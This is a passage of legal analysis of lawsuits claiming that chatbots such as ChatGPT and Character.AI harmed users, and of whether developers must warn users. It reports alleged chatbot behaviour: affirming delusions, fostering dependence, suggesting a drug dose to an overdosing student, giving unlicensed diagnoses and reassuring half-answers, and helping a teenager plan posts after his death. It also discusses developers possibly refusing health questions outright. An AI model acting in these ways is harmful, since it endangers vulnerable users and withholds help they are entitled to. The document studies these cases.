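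Evidence about a teenager's home can be relevant to what caused the harm, and a chatbot developer will want to use it too. But that evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that parents are the gatekeepers, because a company that blames a violent home for a teenager's illness can hardly say it relied on her parents to protect her.

In the federal social media litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated parental controls as part of the product's design. In 2023, she allowed plaintiffs to pursue claims that the platforms were defective because they lacked effective parental controls and robust age verification, and that the companies had failed to warn of known risks. Under that approach, a company is obliged to provide good controls, and providing them does not transfer its other obligations to parents.

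Four states took Meta to trial before her in August 2026. They alleged, among other things, that the company had misled users, their families and the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General. Within days, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, while others put it at about $18 billion. The court has since entered the agreement as a judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

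Teenagers will generally have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also strengthen its age checks and give parents more control, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). An injunction forbids Meta from making further misleading statements about its products' safety features, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

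Under the settlement, Meta's overnight block applies unless a parent lifts it, whereas ChatGPT's quiet hours apply only if a parent sets them. The difference matters most to a child whose parents are busy, absent or unaware of the setting, because only Meta's rule protects that child.

Because Meta settled the states' case, the court did not decide what the company should have told parents. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and may produce clearer rulings.

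### App stores and social networks

An app store can stop a child from downloading a chatbot app. In March 2025 Utah became the first state to require app stores to check ages and obtain parental consent, and Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws within months. Under the Texas law, a store must verify each new user's age group, connect a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for every download or purchase. The store must also tell the app's developer the minor's age group and whether the parent consented.

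California's law, also from 2025, requires less. The person who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age or birth date, and the operating system or app store passes an age bracket to developers that request it. The law doesn't require an identity document or parental approval of each download. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Utah and Louisiana originally set their main requirements to start in May and July 2026.

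Courts have disagreed about laws of this kind. On December 23, 2025, nine days before the Texas law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it on free speech grounds. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter. Texas appealed. By August 2026, a divided appeals court in Cincinnati had ruled to reinstate an Ohio law on parental consent for minors' use of social media, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The Ohio ruling does not settle whether the Texas law is constitutional, because app stores also sell Bible apps, newspapers and calculators and so raise somewhat different issues from social media.

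Even if all these laws survive, an app store would make a poor intermediary. It controls only the app download, and a teenager can open ChatGPT in a browser instead. One approval also covers every later conversation, whether it is about algebra or suicide. The store has no special knowledge of how the model behaves. App age ratings come largely from a developer's own answers to a questionnaire, so a parent who relies on them is mostly relying on the developer. The store may have records of a child's age and purchases, but not of her depression or what she says to the chatbot.

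The consent request could still be useful, because it gives the developer a way to reach the parent. Above the approve button, it could warn the father, as he decides, that the app's safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that he will get no alerts unless he links his account. The developer would have to write this warning, since the store does not know the risk, and the store would deliver it as a pharmacy hands over a printed leaflet.

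A social network may know far more about a teenager. Meta already alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm. It could in principle combine that knowledge with what the teenager tells a chatbot. But Meta is the developer, deployer and platform for Meta AI, so a warning from developer to platform would stay within the same company. A network that carries another company's chatbot might know as much about the user, but it would depend on that company for information about the model and access to the conversation.

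Under the app-store laws, most of the new information goes to the developer. The store tells the developer how old the user is, and California's law treats a developer that receives this age signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. A company that learns a user is 13 will find it harder to argue that it thought she was an adult, or that the store was responsible for protecting her.

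## The view that nobody stands between and the developer must warn the user

If no clinician, business or parent can fill the prescriber's role, a chatbot developer must warn users itself, like any other company that sells to the public. Lawyers for people suing OpenAI take this view. Their petition, which led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), describes their clients as consumers whom ChatGPT injured or killed, and alleges that OpenAI failed to warn consumers about the risks.

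The argument rests partly on the weakness of the other candidates and partly on the claim that nobody is better placed than the developer to protect someone who talks to a chatbot alone at night. A developer tests its model before release and sees complaints and usage data afterward, so it will often learn of a new danger before any doctor or parent does. Unlike the maker of a ladder or a pill, it can also show a warning during the conversation that calls for one.

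A company has to warn only about dangers that are serious and likely enough to justify a warning. Developers can correctly object that a general-purpose chatbot may give bad advice about mushrooms, mortgages or medication, and that nobody would read a warning that covered everything, but they don't have to give one that broad. OpenAI has already singled out suicidal users and users with signs of psychosis or mania by estimating how many there are.

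Before a jury can judge any warning, a family may have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, that the Constitution does not protect its output as speech, and that Section 230, a 1996 statute, does not shield the developer. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of the first two issues.

### The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. She alleged that the company's designers had made its characters seem human, and that her son's relationship with them led to his death. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer protection law among her claims.

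In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product liability and negligence claims. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so she made no finding about why Sewell died or what Character Technologies knew and should have told him or his mother.

Conway also kept the two founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the app. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, called this especially notable for founders of other companies. Several suits against OpenAI also name its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

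In July 2025, Conway refused Character Technologies' request to appeal before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The January 2026 settlement ended the case without a trial or a decision from a higher court. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Product or service

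Strict product liability applies only to products. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines these as tangible goods, plus other things that people buy and use in a sufficiently similar way. Services, such as haircuts, are not products. Software that a company runs on its own servers and updates every few weeks has features of both products and services.

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service. Conway treated it as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in it. A complaint that the app failed to check users' ages concerns design, while a complaint that one character said something cruel might concern expression.

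A warning claim is harder to classify. A notice on the signup screen is part of the app, so its absence looks like a product fault. But the danger it would describe comes from the chatbot's words. Plaintiffs can answer that the danger comes from a general tendency of the model, such as agreeing with whatever a user believes, rather than from any particular idea.

Courts have split on whether social media platforms are products, a question chatbots also raise. National Law Review contrasts two decisions from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook connects its users and so was more like a service. In the federal social media litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to classify whole platforms and asked instead whether each challenged function was a product. Her approach would suit chatbots, since a court could treat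 ChatGPT's age checks or its memory as a product without deciding whether a conversation is one.

In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service." If the court agrees that it is a service and not a product, the plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that treating chatbots as products would bring in a well-developed body of law that some consider highly punitive. But the negligence claims would remain, because California law requires everyone to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, whether they sell goods or services.

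The *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI pleads failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does the same.

Losing the strict liability warning claim would probably hurt a family less than one might expect from the dispute over the word "product". Under the tests in *Himes*, strict liability and negligence claims for failure to warn both depend on what the company knew or could have known.

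Design claims face a further difficulty that warning claims largely avoid. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to identify the design choice that caused a harmful answer, or a safer alternative. But a company can warn users that its model sometimes encourages delusions without knowing why this happens.

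### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits lawsuits over speech as well as laws against it. Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive, as readers have a right to receive books. It did not rely on the chatbot having any rights of its own.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. According to Semafor, she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* overstates the ruling. Conway declined to accept the company's argument at an early stage, and she or another judge could still accept a better one later.

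A developer could build a better argument on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a Ninth Circuit decision. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas and expression in the book. It also rejected the argument that the publisher should have warned readers not to rely fully on the text. To know what to warn about, the publisher would have had to check the contents, and it had no duty to do that.

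A person who asks ChatGPT whether a mushroom is edible is acting much like the readers in *Winter*. But the publisher in that case published the work of outside authors, whereas an AI developer trains the system that writes the answer and measures how often it is wrong. The court also accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because a pilot uses one as a tool, like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. None of these comparisons fits a user who talks to a chatbot for months as if to a friend.

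Even if a chatbot's output is protected speech, a warning claim interferes with it less than most design claims do. A family that argues OpenAI should have added a notice is asking for users to get more information, whereas a claim that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT not to discuss a subject would require a court to penalize the output itself.

The First Amendment also limits compulsory warnings, though, particularly when the facts are disputed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. That case concerned a statute rather than an injured person's lawsuit, but a developer could still use it to resist a warning that chatbots cause psychosis, which researchers have not established. The developer would have more trouble resisting a notice that safeguards can weaken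 in long conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged this.

### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why someone defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. Companies like Section 230 because it can end a case before they have to hand over internal documents.

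Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer depends on who provided the words. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Anderson of the *Daily Journal* that Section 230 does not apply, "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output." Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework," Semafor reports.

A developer could still argue that everything its model outputs derives from text that other people wrote. This argument is weak when the model composes new sentences for one user, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. The argument is stronger when a chatbot searches the web and repeats what it finds.

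A warning claim might survive even where Section 230 applies. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owner of a networking site for models allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find women to assault, and told nobody. The Ninth Circuit let a victim sue for failure to warn because a warning would not have required the site to remove or change anything its users had posted. But in 2024 the same court blocked a warning claim against an anonymous messaging app because the claim was really about harmful messages from users.

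Conway's ruling did not directly address Section 230. Section 230 may matter less for chatbots than it did for social networks, where nearly all the harmful material came from other users.

### The San Francisco cases

Most of the ChatGPT mental health suits described in this section are part of one California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In November 2025, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs petitioned to have one judge hear eight cases together. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants, the same version of ChatGPT and largely the same legal questions, on which appeals courts had given little guidance.

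According to a summary of the motion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases concerned deaths. Adam Raine was 16 and Amaurie Lacey was 17. The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so most of those who died were too old for parental controls. The parents of the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

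In four of the eight cases, the plaintiffs also rely on negligence per se, the theory that breaking a safety law is itself negligent. The petition cites California's criminal statutes on involuntary manslaughter and on helping or encouraging a suicide. A family can use this theory in a civil suit even if no prosecutor brings charges, but it has to show that the company's conduct violated the statute.

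OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition after a hearing on January 30, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that he had coordinated 13 cases, but his written order of February 3 lists 12. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. During the pause, OpenAI could not challenge the complaints, and neither side could file motions about evidence.

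The coordinated cases remain separate claims. The plaintiffs share the work of obtaining documents and questioning witnesses, and one judge decides the common legal questions, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect every case, while a finding that a warning would have saved Zane Shamblin would not help the Raines.

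By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the proceeding, and Microsoft and OpenAI were both defendants. Schulman approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together without undue disagreement.

In the week of October 12, Bernard and Hendrix counted five complaints by private plaintiffs against OpenAI in addition to those of the eight states, and Tech Justice Law announced three of its own that Friday. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the San Francisco proceeding had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026, and still described the choice between product and service as a central legal question in the litigation.

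### Lyons v. OpenAI and the danger to other people

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut home they shared. Soelberg, a former technology worker, had struggled with alcohol and his mental health since 2018. Both estates have sued OpenAI. First County Bank's suit for Adams's estate is part of the San Francisco proceeding. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in December 2025.

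Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his family was spying on him, and finally convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Her law firm, Hagens Berman, adds that OpenAI did not warn consumers about false or misleading output. The firm also says ChatGPT failed to recognize signs of mental illness and either direct him to professional help or end the conversation, although OpenAI had built such responses for other topics.

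OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the similar one in state court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI argued that two suits over the same events were an improper attempt to shop for a favorable court and collect twice. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg denied the request on April 13, 2026. He did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is speech or whether OpenAI's warnings were adequate.

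Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports Seeborg's observation that failure to warn depends on what a company knew or should have known about a risk, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of him harming his mother. By mid-2025, a developer might have had ample evidence that some users became suicidal but much less that any became violent. General knowledge that chatbots can affect mental health may therefore not be enough, because the court would look at the specific danger, as with crocidolite in *Webb*.

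Adams's case raises another difficulty because her estate does not say she was a ChatGPT user who missed a warning. A warning to her son might have protected her if he had believed it, but by Lyons's account he already believed that people close to him were plotting to kill him. To warn Adams herself, OpenAI would have had to know who she was and disclose part of her son's conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, denies that it owed anyone a warning that might have stopped the gunman and says it could not have foreseen his plans. That argument may be weaker in Adams's case if the messages show that her son named her as an enemy for months.

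The orders described so far decide whether, where and how the cases go forward:

| Date | Case | Order |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Garcia* | Allowed product liability and negligence claims to proceed on the facts alleged |
| July 2025 | *Garcia* | Refused an early appeal |
| February 2026 | San Francisco cases | Coordinated 12 cases and paused them |
| April 2026 | *Lyons* | Refused to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one |
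| August 2026 | San Francisco cases | Approved the plaintiffs' legal team |

None of them finds that a chatbot caused a death or that a developer's warning was inadequate. The surviving messages will often make it easy to prove what ChatGPT said to each user. Its effect on the user and what OpenAI knew at the time are still only alleged.

### The warning missing in the Raine case

Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months before he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

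The plaintiffs' petition describes dangers that it says are common to all eight original cases, including Raine's. It alleges that ChatGPT stored intimate details in its memory, imitated human empathy, affirmed whatever users felt and pressed them to keep talking. According to the petition, this made users dependent on ChatGPT and meant it could replace the people in their lives. The petition also alleges that ChatGPT often failed to detect acute distress or respond to it properly.

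Based on these allegations, an adequate warning would have told Adam roughly that ChatGPT only imitates concern, that it tends to agree with people even when they feel hopeless, that some users come to rely on it in place of family and friends, and that it can miss signs that a person is in danger. The usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes covers none of these points.

The petition refers to warning "consumers," and for Adam, who was 16, that should include his parents. A warning might have made Adam more skeptical of a program that seemed to understand him. If warned, his parents, who discovered the conversations only after his death, might have asked to see them or taken the program away. OpenAI did not let parents link their accounts to their children's until five months after he died, but it could have required an adult's email address when a minor signed up and sent the warning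 there.

Tech Justice Law is also litigating the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. "We felt that our son is totally safe," his father, Charbel Habib, said, according to Focal News. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, he said the conversations led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A parent who thinks of a chatbot as a homework tool has no reason to look for conversations like these.

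The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the Raines prove that the systems had flagged their son, OpenAI could no longer say that it could not tell him apart from hundreds of millions of other users. But a company that knows one boy is in immediate danger arguably owes him more than a warning, so this evidence may help the Raines' design claim more than their failure-to-warn claim.

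OpenAI can also argue that in April 2025 it could not have warned of a risk it had not yet learned about. It had not yet published its estimate of how many users discuss suicide, or acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The Raines can reply that Garcia's lawsuit was already six months old and that proper testing would have revealed the problem. Internal documents will probably decide this point. OpenAI will find it much harder to plead ignorance about people who died in 2026.

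### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it.

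The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI did not ignore suicidal users. They also help OpenAI on causation, because California does not presume that a person would have heeded a warning, and a jury may doubt that one more message would have changed the mind of someone who had disregarded a hundred.

However, a referral to a crisis line is an incomplete warning about the product, because it warns the user that he may be in danger but not that the conversation itself could be making things worse. A jury would also want to know what ChatGPT said between the referrals. Meetali Jain, one of the Raines' lawyers, told Anderson that ChatGPT had coached Adam, hours before his death, on how to steal alcohol from his parents.

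OpenAI might also argue that by referring Adam to counselors, it supplied the expert that the learned intermediary doctrine requires. This argument would fail for the same reasons as the one about a patient's own doctor, and also because a crisis counselor knows nothing about someone who never calls.

Adam's history of suicidal thoughts is a more serious problem for his parents' case, because he might have died without ChatGPT. But the Raines do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. In California, the defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and a defendant can be liable for making an existing illness worse. The history also helps the family, because a warning is meant for people with such a history. If OpenAI argues that its product was dangerous only to people who were already ill, it comes close to admitting that those people needed a warning.

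The same evidence can thus help one side on causation and the other on the duty to warn. This difficulty is acute for Lyons, whose own complaint says that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" the delusional world that ChatGPT built around him.

OpenAI can also point to its rules. Users under 18 need a parent's permission, nobody may use the service to promote or facilitate self-harm, and under the terms of use, people must not treat the service's answers as a substitute for professional advice. A company might reasonably say it cannot be responsible for people who break the rules they agreed to.

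This defense works best against a user who deliberately defeats a safeguard, such as by claiming that a question about suicide is for a novel. Even then, misuse normally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and a chatbot company can foresee that users will disguise their questions. The defense is weak against an ordinary user in despair, who is confiding in the chatbot when he says he wants to die. Calling that a breach of contract will not persuade many jurors. California law also lets minors cancel most contracts, so an underage user's agreement may not bind his family. If a jury found a user partly at fault, California law would usually reduce the award rather than bar the claim.

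The terms are also a weak warning. They cover what users may not do and how far to trust the answers, but not what a long, intimate conversation might do to someone who is ill, and most people accept them without reading them. A jury could find them inadequate, as the Massachusetts jury in *MacDonald* found the clotting warning.

Finally, OpenAI said in its response to Bowen Wan's family that newer models handle these conversations better. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the first cases the court coordinated as arising from GPT-4o. If the fault was confined to that retired model, OpenAI has less reason to warn today's users about it, but this would not excuse a failure to warn the people who used it.

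The Habib case will test this claim. According to Focal News, the lawsuit alleges that Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from it. The suit also alleges that the chatbot did not end the conversation, and that in April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. A jury would have to decide whether to believe his father's statement that Mathias "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known there was a risk.

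## The view that the developer should owe what a professional owes

Some lawyers argue that a developer whose chatbot does a professional's work should owe users the same duties as the professional would, however good its warnings are. A warning leaves users to protect themselves, and those most at risk are often least able to do so. A pharmacist or therapist who sees a danger may have to do more than warn about it.

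A chatbot already has some of what makes a prescriber a sound intermediary. It has wide medical knowledge, and after months of conversation it may hold more detail about a user's symptoms and moods than her doctor does, although it cannot examine her. It has less control over access than a prescriber, since it can refuse to answer but cannot stop her from taking a pill. The main thing it lacks is the legal duty. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that AI used in hospitals is subject to licensing, malpractice law and institutional review, while consumer chatbots are not. They cite the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him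 because they could not retrieve the conversation.

Nobody can sue a chatbot, so the duty would fall on its developer. Lawyers have looked for that duty in the rules on pharmacists, people who volunteer help, unlicensed medical practice, and therapists with violent patients.

### What a pharmacist must do

Pharmacists are a promising comparison because they also advise people they have not examined. Many courts do not require pharmacists to warn customers about side effects in general, but several have required them to act on a specific danger they know about.

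In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the pharmacy's records showed that Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and similar painkillers, but it sold her one of them and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court weighed how foreseeable and likely the injury was, how heavy the burden of preventing it would be, and the consequences of imposing that burden. It held that a pharmacy that knows a drug is unsafe for a particular customer must warn the customer or the doctor.

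Indiana's Supreme Court held in *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994) that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous drug when a customer is using it up unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), CVS had given a customer a short list of an antidepressant's side effects that left out a serious one. Massachusetts's highest court held that CVS did not have to warn him of every side effect, but was responsible for the omission if he could reasonably take the list as complete.

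Sam Nelson's death shows how these rules might apply to a chatbot. Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, had talked to ChatGPT about drugs for 18 months. On the night he died, in May 2025, he told it that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, and asked whether the sedative Xanax would ease his nausea. ChatGPT called the combination dangerous and then suggested a dose. He died with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his blood. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped him choose his next drug and began "pushing increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

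Under *Happel*, OpenAI would not have had to investigate Nelson, because he had volunteered the fact that made Xanax dangerous. Under *Hooks*, 18 months of escalating questions would be a pattern that called for a response. *Cottam* would support a claim about the incomplete warning, because a suggested dose implies that someone has taken the danger into account. A careful pharmacist would have refused to suggest any dose, explained that nausea might be a sign of overdose, and told Nelson to call Poison Control or an ambulance.

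The best argument for this approach is that it allows a chatbot to answer some questions about drugs. Public health workers who practice harm reduction assume that some people will use drugs anyway, so they try to make drug use less dangerous. Someone a chatbot refuses to answer may plausibly ask a friend or an online forum instead, but nobody has measured where people go after a refusal or whether they come to more harm.

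The main objection is that a pharmacist has safeguards that a chatbot lacks. The pharmacist works from a real prescription, can call the prescribing doctor, and can refuse to dispense the drug. A chatbot has only what the user types, which may be false or incomplete, and it did not control whether Nelson took Xanax.

These differences matter less when the user states a plain danger, as Nelson did. *Happel* therefore applies fairly well to chatbots, and warning the user would be even less of a burden than a phone call. *Hooks* is harder to apply because it depends on records. If a developer's duty grew with the amount of information its chatbot retained about users, the developer would have a reason to make it retain less.

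According to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the chatbot is not a substitute for medical care. CVS could have made a similar statement about its list.

### Starting to help and doing it badly

*Cottam* reflects a broader rule that a person with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies this rule to anyone who undertakes services they should recognize as necessary for another person's physical safety. The provider is liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care if that carelessness increased the risk or if the other person was hurt because they relied on the provider.

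Gringras, in *Defensive AI*, applies section 323 to chatbots that leave out bad news. In the paper's example, a woman tells a chatbot about persistent headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The system recognizes signs of a pituitary tumor but tells her that headaches are common, that screens strain the eyes, and that she might see her doctor if the symptoms continue. She stops worrying. A physician who described the same symptoms would have got the likely diagnosis and a recommendation for an urgent scan. The contrast is based on IatroBench, Gringras's own study comparing what AI models tell lay people and physicians.

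OpenAI did not have to answer health questions, and early chatbots often refused to. But Gringras argues that a reassuring half-answer can be worse than silence, because it removes the worry that would have sent the woman to a doctor. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a New York department store moved a sick customer to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store owed her no medical care, but it kept anyone else from calling an ambulance by taking her out of sight.

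Gringras also uses *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978). New York City had posted a guard at a school crossing for long enough that a mother let her child walk there alone. A car hit the child on a day when the guard was absent and no one filled in, and the court held the city liable. OpenAI says that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health. In Gringras's view, a disclaimer in the terms of service is like a sign denying responsibility at a crossing where a uniformed guard is standing.

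Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company tells the doctor the full risks because the doctor will explain them to the patient. This theory uses the same reasoning to argue that a chatbot should fully inform users who have no doctor. If it explains the risks fully to doctors but vaguely to lay people, the person with no doctor gets the worst information, even though nobody else will explain the risks to her.

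One objection is that this duty would make every encyclopedia and search engine liable for whatever it left out. Gringras replies that the duty extends only as far as the service performed, and cites *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011). A page of links is a different service from three paragraphs assessing "your" symptoms. The distinction is sound, but *Bell* also shows how plaintiffs can lose. Parents had allegedly promised to prevent underage drinking at their son's party, and two teenagers died in a car crash after leaving it. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the claim because the parents had not done enough to carry out their promise. A developer could use that reasoning against a family who relied on an advertised safeguard that never operated. The same reasoning would help the developer much less if its chatbot had given an hour of personal medical advice.

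Causation is also harder to prove than Gringras suggests. Citing *Hamil v. Bashline*, a 1978 Pennsylvania decision, Gringras argues that the woman need only show that the reassurance made her less likely to see a doctor. But *Hamil* only lets such a case go to a jury, which must still find that the increased risk was a substantial factor in the harm. In California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, an appellate court refused in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991) to compensate a patient who had lost only a chance of recovery. A complete transcript would at least settle what the chatbot said, whereas patients and doctors often dispute what the doctor said.

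A more practical worry is that a duty triggered by helping can discourage help. A developer could avoid section 323 by refusing all health questions, which would most hurt people who cannot get a medical appointment. Developers that promote their chatbots for health are unlikely to go that far but might refuse the hardest questions, where a good answer could save a life.

### Practicing medicine without a license

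Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, arguing that ChatGPT had acted as his doctor without a license. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), when he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a health care provider. But when he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result, asked whether the test was his own and offered to develop a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations got longer.

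ChatGPT then allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. When Winters had dizzy spells, it told him to rest in a recliner and said he'd had far fewer episodes than would be serious. On July 13, 2025, he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs, hours after ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

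California makes it a crime to diagnose or treat illness without a medical license. Winters argues that OpenAI broke this law and was therefore negligent per se, a theory that some families in the suicide cases also use. Winters also sues over defective design and failure to warn. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* lists a claim for negligent undertaking as well, the theory behind section 323. Winters's case has joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

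The licensing theory is attractive because it is based on what the chatbot did rather than what the company calls it. If a neighbor with no medical training had read Winters's lab results, named a disease and prescribed weeks of rest, few people would call that general information. Courts have generally held people who pose as doctors to a doctor's standard of care.

OpenAI replies that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. It can also argue that a license is a poor measure of care. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman blamed a chiropractor's treatment for her paralysis. New York's highest court held that his lack of a medical license did not prove he was careless. She had to show that he lacked a doctor's skill or failed to use it. New York's legislature later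 changed that rule, but the reasoning is still persuasive, because ChatGPT would have been unlicensed even if it had sent Winters to the emergency room and saved his life.

Winters also invokes a newer California law that bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. The law took effect in January 2026, six months after his embolism, and a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor might not violate it.

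The strongest objection is that the remedy would tend to forbid medical advice instead of improving it, because no state offers a general-purpose chatbot a medical license. Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or recommend treatment and to end conversations automatically in a medical emergency. For a man with a clot, ending the conversation is safe only if ChatGPT first tells him to call an ambulance, and explaining why may require something close to a diagnosis. Gringras's theory would push OpenAI the other way, toward telling users everything the system would tell a doctor, so a developer could not fully satisfy both.

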